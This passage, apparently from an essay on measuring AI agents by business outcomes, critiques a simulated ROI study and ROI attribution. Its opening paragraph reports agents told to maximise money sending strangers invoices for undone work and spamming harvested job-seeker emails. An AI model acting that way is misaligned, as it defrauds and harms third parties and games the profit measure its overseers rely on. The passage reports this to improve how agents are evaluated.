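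In an earlier test, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Qwen 3.8 had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but if some of the strangers had paid, a score based only on money would have risen. Running the models cost about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent on everything else, so a measure of profit also has to include that cost.

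### Returns from agents that never ran

A simulation can also leave out the agent. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) proposes eleven measures of an agent's work, including its business value divided by its operating cost. They compared four agent designs across healthcare, finance, marketing, law and customer service, and report that a "hybrid" design completed 88.8% of its tasks and gave the highest return on investment.

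AlShikh and colleagues simulated all of these results, including the human ratings, without running any agents. They gave each design an average and a spread for every measure, based on earlier research and expert opinion, adjusted them for the difficulty of each field, and drew 3,000 random task outcomes. The hybrid design came first largely because they had given it better numbers, and a larger sample would only have reproduced those numbers more precisely. They acknowledge that the framework needs testing with real agents and evaluators. The exercise shows how to calculate the measures, but it is not evidence that a hybrid agent earns more.

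Even with real data, the return depends on what the evaluator counts as value. The help pages cost £2,000 a month to maintain. The ratio of value to running cost is 8.4 if the company credits the pages with the whole fall in calls, worth £16,800, but 2.4 if it credits them only with the 800 calls they prevented. Neither ratio includes the £30,000 cost of the rewrite.

Simulations that run a real agent are most useful before launch. The help-page company could have had a model play hundreds of customers with unusual problems, and would probably have discovered that they struggled to find the telephone number. It could repeat the test within a day whenever a new model came out, and include events too rare or too harmful to wait for, such as a fault that makes routers overheat. But the simulated customers would use the pages as often as the company told them to or the model playing them guessed,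 so only real customers could correct the company's guess about how many callers would switch to a page.
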